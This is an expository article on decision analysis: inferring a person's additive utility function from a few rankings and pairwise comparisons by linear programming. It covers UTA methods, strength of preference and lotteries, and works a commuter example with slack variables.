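# Inferring a Person's Utility Function from a Few Rankings and Pairwise Comparisons

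## What a ranking reveals about a utility function

Utility inference means working out, from a person's judgements about some outcomes, a numerical measure of how much they value those outcomes and others like them. Decision analysts do this when they advise a manager or a public authority, and market researchers do it to predict what people will buy. The principal, whom operations researchers call the "decision maker", is the person whose preferences someone else infers before making a choice on their behalf. An outcome is anything the principal may have to compare or end up with: a job offer, a hotel room, a course of treatment. The evidence is usually limited to a ranking of a few outcomes or to a few comparisons, each a judgement that one outcome is better than another or that the two are equally good. Neither kind of evidence shows how much better one outcome is than another.

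### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to a particular agent and evaluates one item relative to another. Someone who prefers tea to coffee may still dislike both.

Formal treatments start from the relation "at least as good as". The principal strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, and is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other. These treatments usually assume that the relation is complete and transitive. Completeness means that the principal can compare any two outcomes. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

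A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the principal regards A as at least as good as B. According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), such a function exists for a finite set of outcomes if and only if the principal's preferences are complete and transitive. The definition does not equate utility with pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should keep to comparisons. The modern concept takes preferences as basic and derives the numbers from them.

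Both conditions are open to dispute. A classic counterexample to transitivity uses a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who likes unsweetened coffee is indifferent at every step, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. A series of "equally good" answers can therefore hide a preference. Many philosophers also reject completeness, denying that rationality requires an opinion on every pair. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask only that a person could fill the gaps without breaking the other conditions. Anyone who fits a utility function to a few comparisons fills those gaps for the principal.

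### What the order leaves open

An ordinal utility function records only the order of a person's preferences, so any other assignment of numbers that keeps that order represents them equally well. In an interval-scale (also called cardinal) utility function, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers are also meaningful.

Suppose the principal has ranked three outcomes from best to worst. The utilities (3, 2, 1) reproduce that ranking, and so do (100, 2, 1). Someone must then choose for the principal between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. The standard rule is to compare the expected utilities of the two options. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

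| Utilities (best, middle, worst) | Middle outcome for certain | Even gamble between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (100, 2, 1) | 2 | 50.5 |
| (3, 2.8, 1) | 2.8 | 2 |

The two options have equal expected utility under the first assignment. The gamble's expected utility is much higher than the alternative's under the second and lower under the third. All three assignments give the same ranking, so the ranking alone cannot determine which option to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example with four outcomes. An even gamble over outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 has an expected utility of 3, compared with 2.5 for an even gamble over outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but increases the second gamble's expected utility to 5, making it the better option.

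A ranking of three outcomes doesn't show where the middle one lies between the worst and the best. To compare possible positions, we can give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The rescaled utilities represent the same preferences, because the zero and the unit of an interval scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If u is an interval-scale utility function for some preferences, so is a·u + b for any constant b and any positive a. On the 0-to-1 scale, (3, 2, 1) puts the middle outcome at 0.5 and (100, 2, 1) puts it at 1/99, or about 0.01. The ranking permits every position strictly between 0 and 1. Questions about lotteries can narrow this range, but comparing only the three outcomes with one another can't.

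If the principal has ranked all the available outcomes and each can be obtained with certainty, someone acting for them can choose the top one without knowing any utilities. A ranking may not be enough when results are uncertain or when the principal has never judged some of the available outcomes. In practice, the second problem almost always arises.

### Why a few dozen answers are few

With n outcomes there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, fifty make 1,225, and a thousand make 499,500. A person will answer a few dozen questions at most, so their judgements cover a small fraction of the pairs that could matter.

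Transitivity reduces the number of comparisons needed to rank outcomes, but only to a limited extent. It lets 49 comparisons between neighbours determine a full ranking of fifty outcomes, but nobody knows in advance which outcomes are neighbours. No comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the orders still possible, and fifty outcomes have so many possible orders that no method can guarantee a full ranking in fewer than 215 comparisons. For ten outcomes, the minimum is 22.

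The number of possible outcomes also grows quickly when we describe them by attributes such as price or travel time. Five attributes with four levels each give 1,024 possible outcomes and 523,776 pairs. Thirty comparisons include at most 60 of those outcomes. Without a further assumption, the utilities of the remaining outcomes, at least 964 of them, could be anything.

Inference from sparse judgements must therefore rely on assumptions about the form of the utility function, so that an answer about one outcome also gives information about others. The most common assumption is that the function is additive, meaning that an outcome's utility is the sum of a separate function of each attribute, called a marginal utility function. In the example just given, additivity reduces the number of unknowns from 1,022 to 14. Each of the five attributes has three levels above its worst, which makes 15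 unknowns, and fixing the top of the scale removes one. A second common assumption is monotonicity, for instance that a lower price is never worse.

However, most of what the fitted function implies about outcomes the principal has not judged comes from its assumed form, which the principal has never agreed to.

### Linear programs and polyhedra on a sheet of paper

A small example shows how to represent comparisons geometrically. A secretary books hotel rooms for the principal. Rooms may be quiet or noisy, central or remote, and with or without breakfast, so there are eight kinds of room and 28 pairs to compare. The secretary assumes that utility is additive, with quiet contributing x, a central location y and breakfast z, all at least 0. The room with no advantages gets utility 0 and the room with all three gets 1, so z = 1 − x − y, which leaves two unknowns.

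With x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, the possible values fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) before the principal answers anything. The principal then makes three comparisons.

| The principal prefers | to | which requires | in terms of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet only | central only | x ≥ y | x ≥ y |
| central with breakfast | quiet only | y + z ≥ x | x ≤ 1/2 |
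| central only | breakfast only | y ≥ z | x + 2y ≥ 1 |

Each requirement is a linear inequality, which means a weighted sum of the unknowns must be at least, or at most, some number. Its graph is a straight line with one permitted side. Points on the line represent ties, so methods that require a strict preference exclude points on or very near it. The three requirements leave a smaller triangle with corners at (1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2). Its area is one twenty-fourth of the original triangle's.

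Every point in the small triangle is a compatible utility function, meaning one of the assumed form that reproduces all the answers. Together, these points form the compatible set. With three unknowns, the set would be a solid with flat faces, and with 14 it is the equivalent shape in 14 dimensions. A region bounded by linear inequalities is called a polyhedron. It is convex, meaning it has no dents, so the average of any two compatible functions is also compatible.

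A linear program is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear expression over such a region. A vertical ruler sliding right across the small triangle last touches it at x = 1/2, the greatest possible value of quiet, and sliding left gives the least, x = 1/3. In a bounded region the extreme value always occurs at some corner (here two corners share the maximum), so the classic algorithm moves from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is better. Computers solve problems with thousands of unknowns this way.

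From worst to best, the order of the eight rooms must be: no advantages, breakfast only, central only, quiet only, central with breakfast, quiet with breakfast, quiet and central, all three. Three comparisons and one assumption are therefore enough to order all 28 pairs, apart from possible ties at the edges of the region. Larger problems are rarely settled this completely.

Although comparisons carry only order, the answers have also yielded some information about size. The second comparison sets quiet against central location and breakfast together, so it bounds the contribution of quiet by the sum of the other two. *Estimation of Attribute Weights from Preference Comparisons* works out the theoretical basis for obtaining an interval-scale function of several attributes from ordinal data in this way. It recommends that analysts also collect comparisons of pairs of pairs, in which the principal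 judges one difference against another.

The value of x may still lie anywhere between 1/3 and 1/2, so the secretary cannot tell whether the principal would give up a quiet room without other advantages for a 40 per cent chance of the best room and a 60 per cent chance of the worst. Even an exact value of x might not predict that choice, because it would come from trade-offs among outcomes that involve no risk. Using it to rank gambles assumes that the principal's attitude to risk has no separate effect on the ranking. A cautious person might put x at 0.35 and still refuse the gamble.

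A fourth answer could also leave the region empty. Suppose the principal prefers a central room with breakfast to a quiet room with breakfast. Breakfast adds the same value to both rooms, so y must exceed x, but the first answer requires the reverse. *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) states that if the system of inequalities is contradictory, no additive function can rank the judged outcomes as the principal did. The contradiction alone does not show why. The principal may have misread a question, or may really care less about noise when breakfast is included. The second case violates preferential independence, the condition that preferences over some attributes do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. An additive function requires this condition, so none can represent the principal's preferences, even though the principal has made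 no mistake.

### Where the methods come from

The idea of recovering numbers from order came largely from mathematical psychology. Nonmetric multidimensional scaling places objects in a space so that the distances between them match the order of people's similarity judgements. Conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey set out in 1964, concerns how several variables jointly affect the ordering of another. According to Quirk's *A short history of conjoint analysis*, the marketing professor Paul Green recognised just before 1970 that this work might explain how buyers make complex purchases. He and Vithala Rao published their proposal in 1971. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Green (1986) recalled that the two had already helped bring multidimensional scaling into marketing to map how consumers perceive products. They hoped conjoint analysis would complement it by estimating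 utilities. Industry adopted the technique quickly, and Green counted hundreds of applications by the time he wrote.

Linear programming entered the same field in the 1970s with LINMAP, a procedure that estimates attribute weights from paired comparisons. In operations research, *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making* (Jacquet-Lagreze and Siskos, 1982) introduced UTA (from the French *utilités additives*), a method that uses linear programming to fit additive utility functions to a ranking. The title refers to a "set" because many functions may reproduce the same ranking. *UTA Methods* (Siskos, Grigoroudis and Matsatsinis, 2016) surveys the techniques that grew from UTA. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) starts from the 1982 model and adds a way to select which attributes to include.

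Computer scientists took up the problem later. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) compares the machine-learning field of preference learning with its older counterpart in operations research. It finds that the two share a major goal but differ in their origins, assumptions and standards of success. Writers on AI safety became interested because a system that acts for people needs some account of what they want. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Utility Extraction*, last updated in 2020, defines utility extraction as semi-automatically acquiring a decision maker's preferences about the outcomes of a decision problem. It adds that real behaviour is often inconsistent, and that methods which assume consistency can extract only trivial utility functions.

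### The order of the work

The work follows much the same order in every field. The analyst describes the outcomes by their attributes and decides what kind of question to ask. The principal then judges a reference set, a small selection of outcomes from which the analyst will infer preferences over all the rest. To fit the utilities, the analyst turns these judgements into inequalities and searches for utilities that satisfy them. If none do, the analyst either takes the conflicting answers back to the principal or allows some judgements to be violated, with a penalty. The analyst then tests the assumed form, preferably against judgements not used in the fit, before looking for an outcome that does well under all the compatible functions. If those functions lead to different choices, the analyst asks the principal another question that bears on the difference and fits again.

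## Choosing the outcomes, the attributes and the kind of judgement

Before asking the first question, the analyst decides which outcomes the utility function will cover, how to describe them and what to ask about them. These decisions matter a great deal because much of a fitted utility function comes from its assumed form.

### A finite set of outcomes

Methods that use linear programming usually assume a finite domain. The analyst either lists the outcomes or chooses a few levels for each attribute and treats every combination of levels as an outcome. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) starts from a finite set of outcomes and gives each attribute a worst and a best level. Having finitely many levels for every attribute is useful in practice because a finite set of linear inequalities can then express both the assumed form of the function and the principal's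 answers (Ha and Haddawy, 1999, *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*).

The reference set may include outcomes that nobody can choose. *CUT* (Argyris, Morton and Figueira, 2014) allows hypothetical outcomes if they help the principal to express preferences, and past decisions can serve too. Outcomes outside the domain are more of a problem. If the most expensive hotel room the secretary considered costs €200 a night, the fitted function is undefined for a room at €240. The secretary could extend the price curve, but none of the answers would provide evidence about the added part.

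The simplest model has a separate unknown utility for every outcome. Suppose the secretary now describes rooms by price, noise, distance from the meeting, size and breakfast, with four levels of each. This is the earlier case of 1,024 outcomes and 1,022 unknowns. The principal's answers imply nothing about other pairs of rooms except what follows by transitivity, and a room that appears in none of the answers could have any utility between 0 and 1.

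One room dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Under monotonicity, a dominated room cannot have the higher utility. Dominance orders 98,976 of the 523,776 pairs on this grid, or about 19 per cent. The remaining pairs involve a trade-off between attributes.

An additive function replaces the table with 15 increments, 14 of which can vary independently. Each increment is the gain in utility from one level of an attribute to the next. Every room's utility is a sum of some of these increments, so an answer about two rooms also restricts the utilities of hundreds of rooms the principal has never seen. A table may still be better for a short list, such as six job offers, because only four utilities are unknown once the best and worst are fixed, and a table requires no assumption about how salary and location combine.

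### The additive form

An additive utility function has the form

u(a) = u₁(a₁) + u₂(a₂) + … + uₙ(aₙ)

where aᵢ is the level of outcome a on attribute i and uᵢ is the marginal utility function for that attribute. The usual normalisation sets every uᵢ to 0 at its worst level and makes the values at the best levels add up to 1. Total utility then runs from 0 to 1.

These conventions don't restrict the preferences we can model. According to Greco and colleagues, we can add a different constant to each marginal function and still represent the same preferences, provided we multiply all the functions by the same positive number. The marginal functions therefore share a unit, so a gain of 0.1 on price exactly offsets a loss of 0.1 on noise.

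Some analysts write the same function as a weighted sum, with each marginal function rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attribute's weight is then the value its marginal function had at the best level before rescaling. This weight depends on the range of levels as well as on the principal. If the secretary drops all rooms above €160, the gap between the worst and best prices shrinks and the relative weight of price falls, although the principal cares about money as much as before.

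Additivity requires preferential independence. For example, the principal's trade-off between price and size must be the same with breakfast as without it. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) gives the standard theorem that, with three or more attributes, an additive function exists if and only if every subset of the attributes is preferentially independent of the rest. Two attributes need a further condition on trade-offs. The theorem assumes continuous attributes. On a finite grid, independence is still necessary but may not be sufficient, so the analyst must also check whether the inequalities have a solution.

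### Straight lines, breakpoints and monotone curves

The simplest marginal function is a straight line, so every euro off the price adds the same utility. Each attribute then has a single unknown, its weight. Greco and colleagues remark that analysts use the resulting weighted sum even more often than the general additive function, "in spite of its simplistic form".

A piecewise linear function has straight segments that meet at breakpoints. Suppose the price curve has segments between €200, €160, €120 and €80, and the increments in utility over them are p₁, p₂ and p₃, in that order. A price of €130 covers the first segment and three quarters of the second, so it contributes p₁ + 0.75p₂. The coefficients 1 and 0.75 depend only on the price, so utility is linear in the unknown increments even though the curve bends. Grillo and Zappalà (2026), in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression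 with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, use this representation because monotonicity then requires only that no increment be negative.

Other assumptions about shape are just as easy to add. For steps of equal width, diminishing returns mean p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃. Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando give simple formulations for concave, convex and S-shaped curves and use them in a study of preferences for vehicle technologies. *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (2016) replaces the straight segments with polynomials.

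Too few breakpoints can make reasonable answers look contradictory. A principal might accept a noisier room to bring the price down from €200 to €160, but not accept the same extra noise to bring it down from €120 to €80. A linear price function values both €40 savings equally, so it can't reproduce both answers. Adding a breakpoint at €140 removes the conflict.

Each extra breakpoint also adds an unknown. If the analyst splits existing segments without collecting more answers, all the functions that were compatible before remain compatible, and others become compatible.

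| Marginal functions for five attributes with four levels each | Unknowns | Free after fixing the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 4 |
| Two segments per attribute | 10 | 9 |
| Monotone, with no other restriction | 15 | 14 |

*Expressiveness and robustness measures for the evaluation of an additive value function* (Kadziński, Ghaderi and colleagues, 2017) defines a model's expressiveness as how well it can reproduce the principal's answers, and its robustness as how stable the resulting recommendation is across the functions compatible with those answers. Richer models tend to be more expressive but less robust.

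*Preference Construction* (2025) points out that a piecewise linear function with enough segments can approximate any non-linear one. It suggests choosing the number of segments by cross-validation, in which the analyst fits the function to some of the answers and checks its predictions on the others. With thirty answers, though, the choice between two and three segments may depend on just one or two of them.

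Greco and colleagues call the choice of breakpoints "arbitrary and restrictive" and use none. They require only that each marginal function never decrease. The problem stays finite because only the levels that occur among the outcomes matter. On a four-level grid, this is equivalent to placing a breakpoint at every level. On a list of 40 rooms with 40 different prices, however, price alone has 39 increments, and a few dozen answers will constrain most of them only loosely.

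A rough approximation of the utility function may be enough to order outcomes. Grillo and Zappalà simulated principals whose true utilities followed exponential curves and fitted functions with three straight segments per attribute, so the fitted form was always wrong. Their most accurate method still ordered about 85 per cent of pairs correctly, averaged over all their settings, but it ranked the truly best outcome first only about half the time.

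### Requirements on the attributes

Greco and colleagues require a set of attributes to be exhaustive, monotone and non-redundant. The set is exhaustive if any two outcomes with the same levels on every attribute are equally good. It is monotone if improving an outcome on one attribute never makes it compare worse with another outcome. It is non-redundant if removing any attribute would break one of the other two conditions.

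The analyst has to redefine some attributes to meet the second condition. For example, a room can be too warm or too cold. If the analyst knows the ideal temperature, they can split the scale there and let utility rise up to it and fall above it.

Redundant attributes leave their weights undetermined. Suppose the secretary records both the distance to the meeting in metres and the walking time in minutes, and the two are proportional for every room so far. Any division of weight between them then gives the same utilities. The division starts to matter when a new room is across a river, a short distance away but a long walk.

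A missing attribute is a more serious fault, and the only sure sign of it is that the principal prefers one of two rooms whose recorded attributes are identical. Suppose the cheap rooms all lack air conditioning and the secretary has not recorded this. The principal ranks the expensive rooms first. Monotonicity prevents the price curve from rewarding a higher price, so the linear program either has no solution or attributes the preference to something else the expensive rooms share, such as size. The resulting function may reproduce the whole ranking but underrate a small, cheap room that does have air conditioning.

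That is a reason to record more attributes, but with each one added, the same answers give a less accurate ranking. In the simulations by Grillo and Zappalà, the best method put 26 per cent of outcomes at exactly the right rank with three attributes and 18 per cent with nine.

The wording of the levels also matters. Argyris and colleagues give the example of a funding body that rates the impact of research projects as none, national or international. Their method requires the step from none to national to be worth at least as much as the step from national to international. If the principal disagrees, they suggest making the description of the middle level more demanding or adding a fourth level for European significance. The analyst is then designing the scale to suit the method, which is harmless as long as the principal judges projects by the new descriptions.

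### Pairs, choices and rankings

Ha and Haddawy suggest asking about whole outcomes because most people can compare two films they have seen, but few could rate costume designers, even if they like films with good costumes. All the common kinds of judgement about whole outcomes translate into linear inequalities. A linear program cannot use a strict inequality, so "better" becomes "better by at least δ", for some small positive margin δ.

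| Judgement | Linear constraint |
|---|---|
| a is better than b | u(a) − u(b) ≥ δ |
| a and b are equally good | u(a) − u(b) = 0 |
| a₁, a₂, …, aₘ is a ranking from best to worst | u(aₖ) − u(aₖ₊₁) ≥ δ for each neighbouring pair |
| a over b is a stronger preference than b over c | [u(a) − u(b)] − [u(b) − u(c)] ≥ δ |
| lottery p is better than lottery q | p·u − q·u ≥ δ |

A comparison of two outcomes shows only which one ranks higher if each outcome has its own separate utility, but in an additive function it also limits the relative sizes of the utility differences between attribute levels, because attributes on which the outcomes agree cancel out. Suppose room A costs €120 and room B costs €160, B is one level quieter, and the rooms are otherwise alike. If the principal prefers A, the drop in price from €160 to €120 must be worth at least δ more than the one-level reduction in noise. A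 comparison in which one room dominates the other is nearly useless, since monotonicity already implies the answer.

A ranking of m outcomes needs only m − 1 inequalities, one for each pair of neighbours, and these imply the order of every other pair. A ranking is transitive by construction, so it hides any cycle that separate comparisons might have revealed. Greco and colleagues accept an incomplete set of comparisons, which lets the principal skip pairs they find hard. Dias and colleagues ask the principal to choose from several outcomes. Picking one of five gives four inequalities, each placing the chosen outcome above one of the others, but leaves the order of the other four unknown.

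Long rankings are also harder to get right, because larger sets contain outcomes that are closer in utility. Grillo and Zappalà had their simulated principals rank three, four or five outcomes at a time. The share of reversed pairs among noisy principals rose from 18.7 per cent with three outcomes to 24.5 per cent with five. Ranking five at a time still gave the most accurate overall order, but ranking four was best for finding the top outcome, succeeding 51.9 per cent of the time, against 50.3 for five and 48.4 for three. A principal who makes many mistakes does better with several short rankings than with one long one.

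### Strength of preference

If a principal ranks three outcomes, and the worst is assigned a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, the ranking only places the middle outcome somewhere between 0 and 1. If the principal adds that going from the middle outcome to the best is a bigger improvement than going from the worst to the middle, the middle outcome's utility must be below 0.5.

Smith and Dyer describe a doctor considering academic posts in five cities. She gives San Francisco 100 points, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. Her scores imply that moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points). A function that represents both the order of outcomes and the order of the differences between them is called a measurable value function. Dyer and Sarin developed the theory for outcomes with several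 attributes in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (1979).

Some economists and decision theorists doubt that it means anything to judge one improvement bigger than another, because no choice, real or hypothetical, corresponds to that judgement. Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that he would respond to such a question "by asking what it meant".

Expressing differences in money partly answers this objection. If the doctor is indifferent between $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, the difference between the cities is worth $20,000 to her, and she can compare that sum with others. But the analyst must then assume that the difference would be worth $20,000 at any salary, which makes value linear in money. Dyer's own defence is that, in his experience, people are quite willing to compare improvements, with or without money.

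An analyst who accepts the judgements may face a second difficulty. Preferential independence guarantees that an additive function can represent the order of outcomes, but the differences between that function's values may not match the strengths of the principal's preferences. For them to match, the preferences must also satisfy difference independence, which means that the improvement from one level of an attribute to another is equally large whatever the levels of the other attributes. Argyris and colleagues mention a home buyer who values extra floor space more near the city centre, where the flat would be a good place to entertain. Her preferences violate difference independence even if she always prefers more space and a shorter distance to the centre.

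Smith and Dyer work through a case with three attributes: quality of life q, years of life l and annual consumption c. The principal's value function is q × √l × f(c), where f is increasing. Preferential independence holds, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an additive function can represent the order of outcomes. The midpoint between q = 0.2 and q = 1 is 0.6 when judged by strength of preference, because value is proportional to q, but about 0.447 in the additive function, which contains the logarithm of q.

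Suppose this principal says, truthfully, that going from 0.5 to 1 is a bigger improvement than going from 0.2 to 0.5. In the additive function that orders the outcomes correctly, the first step adds less than the second, since ln(1/0.5) is 0.69 and ln(0.5/0.2) is 0.92. If the linear program already contains enough ordinary comparisons, adding the strength-of-preference answer would leave it with no solution, even though the principal's answers are consistent. An analyst who mixes the two kinds of judgement should therefore check difference independence first.

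The extra information seems worth having where the condition is plausible. Argyris and colleagues, who use concave rather than additive functions, tested their procedure on several people choosing a flat and on simulated project portfolios. Asking about strength of preference made the procedure considerably more effective.

Grillo and Zappalà use blank cards to elicit strength of preference. The principal ranks a few outcomes and puts more blank cards between neighbours that are further apart in preference. In simulations, the cards raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 83.5 to 84.6 per cent and the share of runs that identified the best outcome from 46.9 to 50.2 per cent. After a single session, they made almost no difference. The simulated principals placed cards in strict proportion to differences in utility, apart from random error, and real people may be less regular.

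### Lotteries and the standard gamble

A lottery gives each outcome a probability. Because the probabilities are known, the expected utility p·u is linear in the unknown utilities. A choice between lotteries therefore adds one more linear inequality. The same holds for the more general multilinear functions that Ha and Haddawy use, which allow attributes to interact. With n attributes, such a function has 2ⁿ − 1 coefficients, or 31 for five attributes, even when the analyst already knows the shape of every marginal function.

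In a standard gamble, the principal compares an outcome for certain with a chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The analyst varies the chance until the principal is indifferent. If that happens at 55 per cent, the utility of the certain outcome is

0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.55.

The principal can bound an outcome's utility without naming the exact point of indifference. Someone who prefers the certain outcome to a 40 per cent chance of the best, but prefers a 70 per cent chance of the best to the certain outcome, places the certain outcome's utility between 0.4 and 0.7. Further questions can narrow the interval until the principal can no longer tell the options apart. Strength-of-preference comparisons among a fixed list of outcomes can't be refined in this way, because the list contains a limited number of differences to compare.

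In the earlier example with eight kinds of hotel room, three comparisons placed the utility of the central room with breakfast between 1/2 and 2/3. If the person were indifferent between that room and the gamble at 55 per cent, its utility would be 0.55 and the contribution of quiet would be 0.45. The contribution of a central location could still be anything from 0.275 to 0.45, because one gamble fixes only one combination of the unknowns.

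This calculation again assumes that the principal's attitude to risk has no separate effect. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* distinguishes a function u, derived from choices among gambles, from a function v, derived from judgements of strength of preference. It calls them fundamentally different measurements and reports behavioural differences between them.

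Suppose a cautious principal's u is the square root of v. The two functions rank riskless outcomes identically, but an outcome with u = 0.55 has a v of about 0.30. The principal regards this outcome as less than a third of the way from worst to best, yet prefers it to an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes. If v is additive, u is not, because the square root of a sum is not a sum of separate functions of its terms.

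*Preference Construction* says that a concave marginal function reflects aversion to risk and a convex one a taste for it. This holds for a function derived from gambles, but if the function was fitted to comparisons of outcomes that are certain, its curve may reflect only diminishing returns. Smith and Dyer add that even describing the curve as diminishing returns is meaningful only if the function also represents strength of preference.

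The form of the gamble question matters too. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) reviews experiments dating back to work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971. Participants chose between a high chance of a moderate prize and a low chance of a large one and, in other questions, valued each lottery on its own. They appeared more averse to risk when choosing than when valuing. A utility of 0.55 obtained by asking for the point of indifference may therefore differ from the utility implied by a series of choices, and random error in the answers may account for part of the gap.

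### Uncertain attributes

Sometimes the uncertainty lies in the attributes themselves. The secretary may know that a hotel gives its guests a quiet room 70 per cent of the time. Stochastic UTA, which Siskos proposed in 1983 as an extension of the UTA method, handles such cases by replacing each attribute level with a probability distribution over levels. The utility of an outcome becomes

u(a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ uᵢⱼ

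where dᵢⱼ is the probability that outcome a has level j on attribute i, and uᵢⱼ is the marginal utility of that level. If quiet contributes x, this hotel's chance of quiet contributes 0.7x. The analyst can fit the function to a ranking of uncertain outcomes by the same linear program as before, because the unknowns still enter linearly. The result is a utility function for decisions under risk, since the principal's ranking already reflects their attitude to the uncertainty.

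The formula ignores how the attributes vary together. Suppose a room at one hotel is equally likely to be quiet and central or noisy and remote, while a room at another is equally likely to be quiet and remote or noisy and central. Both hotels offer a 50 per cent chance of quiet and a 50 per cent chance of a central location, so an additive function must rate them equally. But a principal who dreads a noisy, remote room would choose the second hotel.

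Ha and Haddawy give conditions under which options can be compared one attribute at a time. If one option has at least as high an expected marginal utility as another on every attribute, it is at least as good overall when the utility function is additive or the attributes are probabilistically independent within each option. This inference can fail for multiplicative utility functions when the attributes are correlated.

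The error may be tolerable in practice. *Simplified approaches for multicriteria decision making under uncertainty* (1995) reports simulations that compared simple additive aggregation with full multiattribute utility theory, which needs the joint distribution of all the attributes and much more complicated questions. The simpler method changed the order of the options very little, especially compared with the imprecision involved in questioning any principal. But an average over many simulated problems is less reassuring for a principal who wants to avoid one particular combination. The secretary can check for this by asking about the two hotels directly.

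## Fitting utilities by linear programming with slack variables

A single linear program can find marginal utility functions that reproduce the principal's judgements, or come as close as possible if none can. Slack variables let the functions violate a judgement, and the program penalizes each violation.

Siskos and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a commuter who has ranked five ways of getting to work at peak hours. The RER is the Paris region's express rail network.

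| Rank | Outcome | Chance of a seat | Minutes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RER | little | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | Metro 1 | great | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | Metro 2 | none | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | Bus | none | 40 | 6 |
| 4 | Taxi | certain | 30 | 30 |

The chance of getting a seat measures comfort and has four levels: none, little, great and certain. *UTA Methods & Applications Part I* (Siskos, 2018) gives the taxi a great chance of a seat in its table but treats the seat as certain in its formulas. The calculation below follows the formulas.

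### Unknowns and interpolation

The analyst first sets breakpoints on each attribute. Here they are prices of 30, 16 and 2, journey times of 40, 30, 20 and 10 minutes, and the four comfort levels. The unknowns are the increments in utility between neighbouring breakpoints, counted from the worst level. Price has two, w₁₁ (from 30 down to 16) and w₁₂ (from 16 down to 2). Time has three, w₂₁, w₂₂ and w₂₃, and so does comfort, w₃₁, w₃₂ and w₃₃.

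All the times and comfort levels in the table fall on breakpoints, but most of the prices don't, so the analyst interpolates along a straight line. The RER's price of 3 is 13/14 of the way from 16 to 2. It therefore contributes w₁₁ + 0.93w₁₂. Adding up the contributions of the three attributes gives each outcome's utility:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| RER | w₁₁ + 0.93w₁₂ + w₂₁ + w₂₂ + w₂₃ + w₃₁ |
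| Metro 1 | w₁₁ + 0.86w₁₂ + w₂₁ + w₂₂ + w₃₁ + w₃₂ |
| Metro 2 | w₁₁ + w₁₂ + w₂₁ + w₂₂ |
| Bus | w₁₁ + 0.71w₁₂ |
| Taxi | w₂₁ + w₃₁ + w₃₂ + w₃₃ |

The bus gets credit only for its price, because it has the worst journey time and comfort. The taxi gets no credit for its price.

### Constraints

Each pair of neighbours in the ranking supplies one constraint, which includes the margin δ unless the two are tied. With δ = 0.05, subtracting one row of the last table from another gives:

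| Judgement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| RER over Metro 1 | 0.07w₁₂ + w₂₃ − w₃₂ ≥ 0.05 |
| Metro 1 tied with Metro 2 | −0.14w₁₂ + w₃₁ + w₃₂ = 0 |
| Metro 2 over Bus | 0.29w₁₂ + w₂₁ + w₂₂ ≥ 0.05 |
| Bus over Taxi | w₁₁ + 0.71w₁₂ − w₂₁ − w₃₁ − w₃₂ − w₃₃ ≥ 0.05 |

Monotonicity requires every increment to be at least 0. Some analysts set a small positive minimum instead, so that a better level always adds utility. Normalisation requires the eight increments to add up to 1.

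### Slack variables and the objective

So far the program has a solution only if some additive function with these breakpoints reproduces the whole ranking. To guarantee a solution, the analyst gives each outcome two slack variables. One of them, σ⁺, lowers the utility of an outcome that the function rates too high for its place in the ranking. The other, σ⁻, raises the utility of an outcome that it rates too low. The constraints then apply to the corrected utilities

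u′(a) = u(a) − σ⁺(a) + σ⁻(a).

The complete program is:

- minimise the sum of σ⁺(a) + σ⁻(a) over all the judged outcomes;
- subject to u′(a) − u′(b) ≥ δ if a ranks immediately above b, and u′(a) − u′(b) = 0 if they are tied;
- with all increments adding up to 1, and no increment or slack variable below 0.

For the commuter, this gives 18 unknowns (eight increments and ten slack variables) and five constraints, plus the requirement that no unknown be negative. Greco and colleagues give σ⁺ and σ⁻ the opposite signs, which doesn't change the solution.

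The objective counts every unit of slack equally, so a correction of 0.1 to one outcome adds as much to the total as corrections of 0.01 to ten outcomes. Squaring the corrections would penalise the single large one more heavily, but the objective would no longer be linear. Siskos (1983), in *Application de la méthode UTA I à un problème de sélection*, preferred the linear form because a linear program is certain to reach the true minimum, while rival methods of the time, such as the least-squares method MORALS, could stop at a solution that was only the best in its neighbourhood.

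### The published solution, checked by hand

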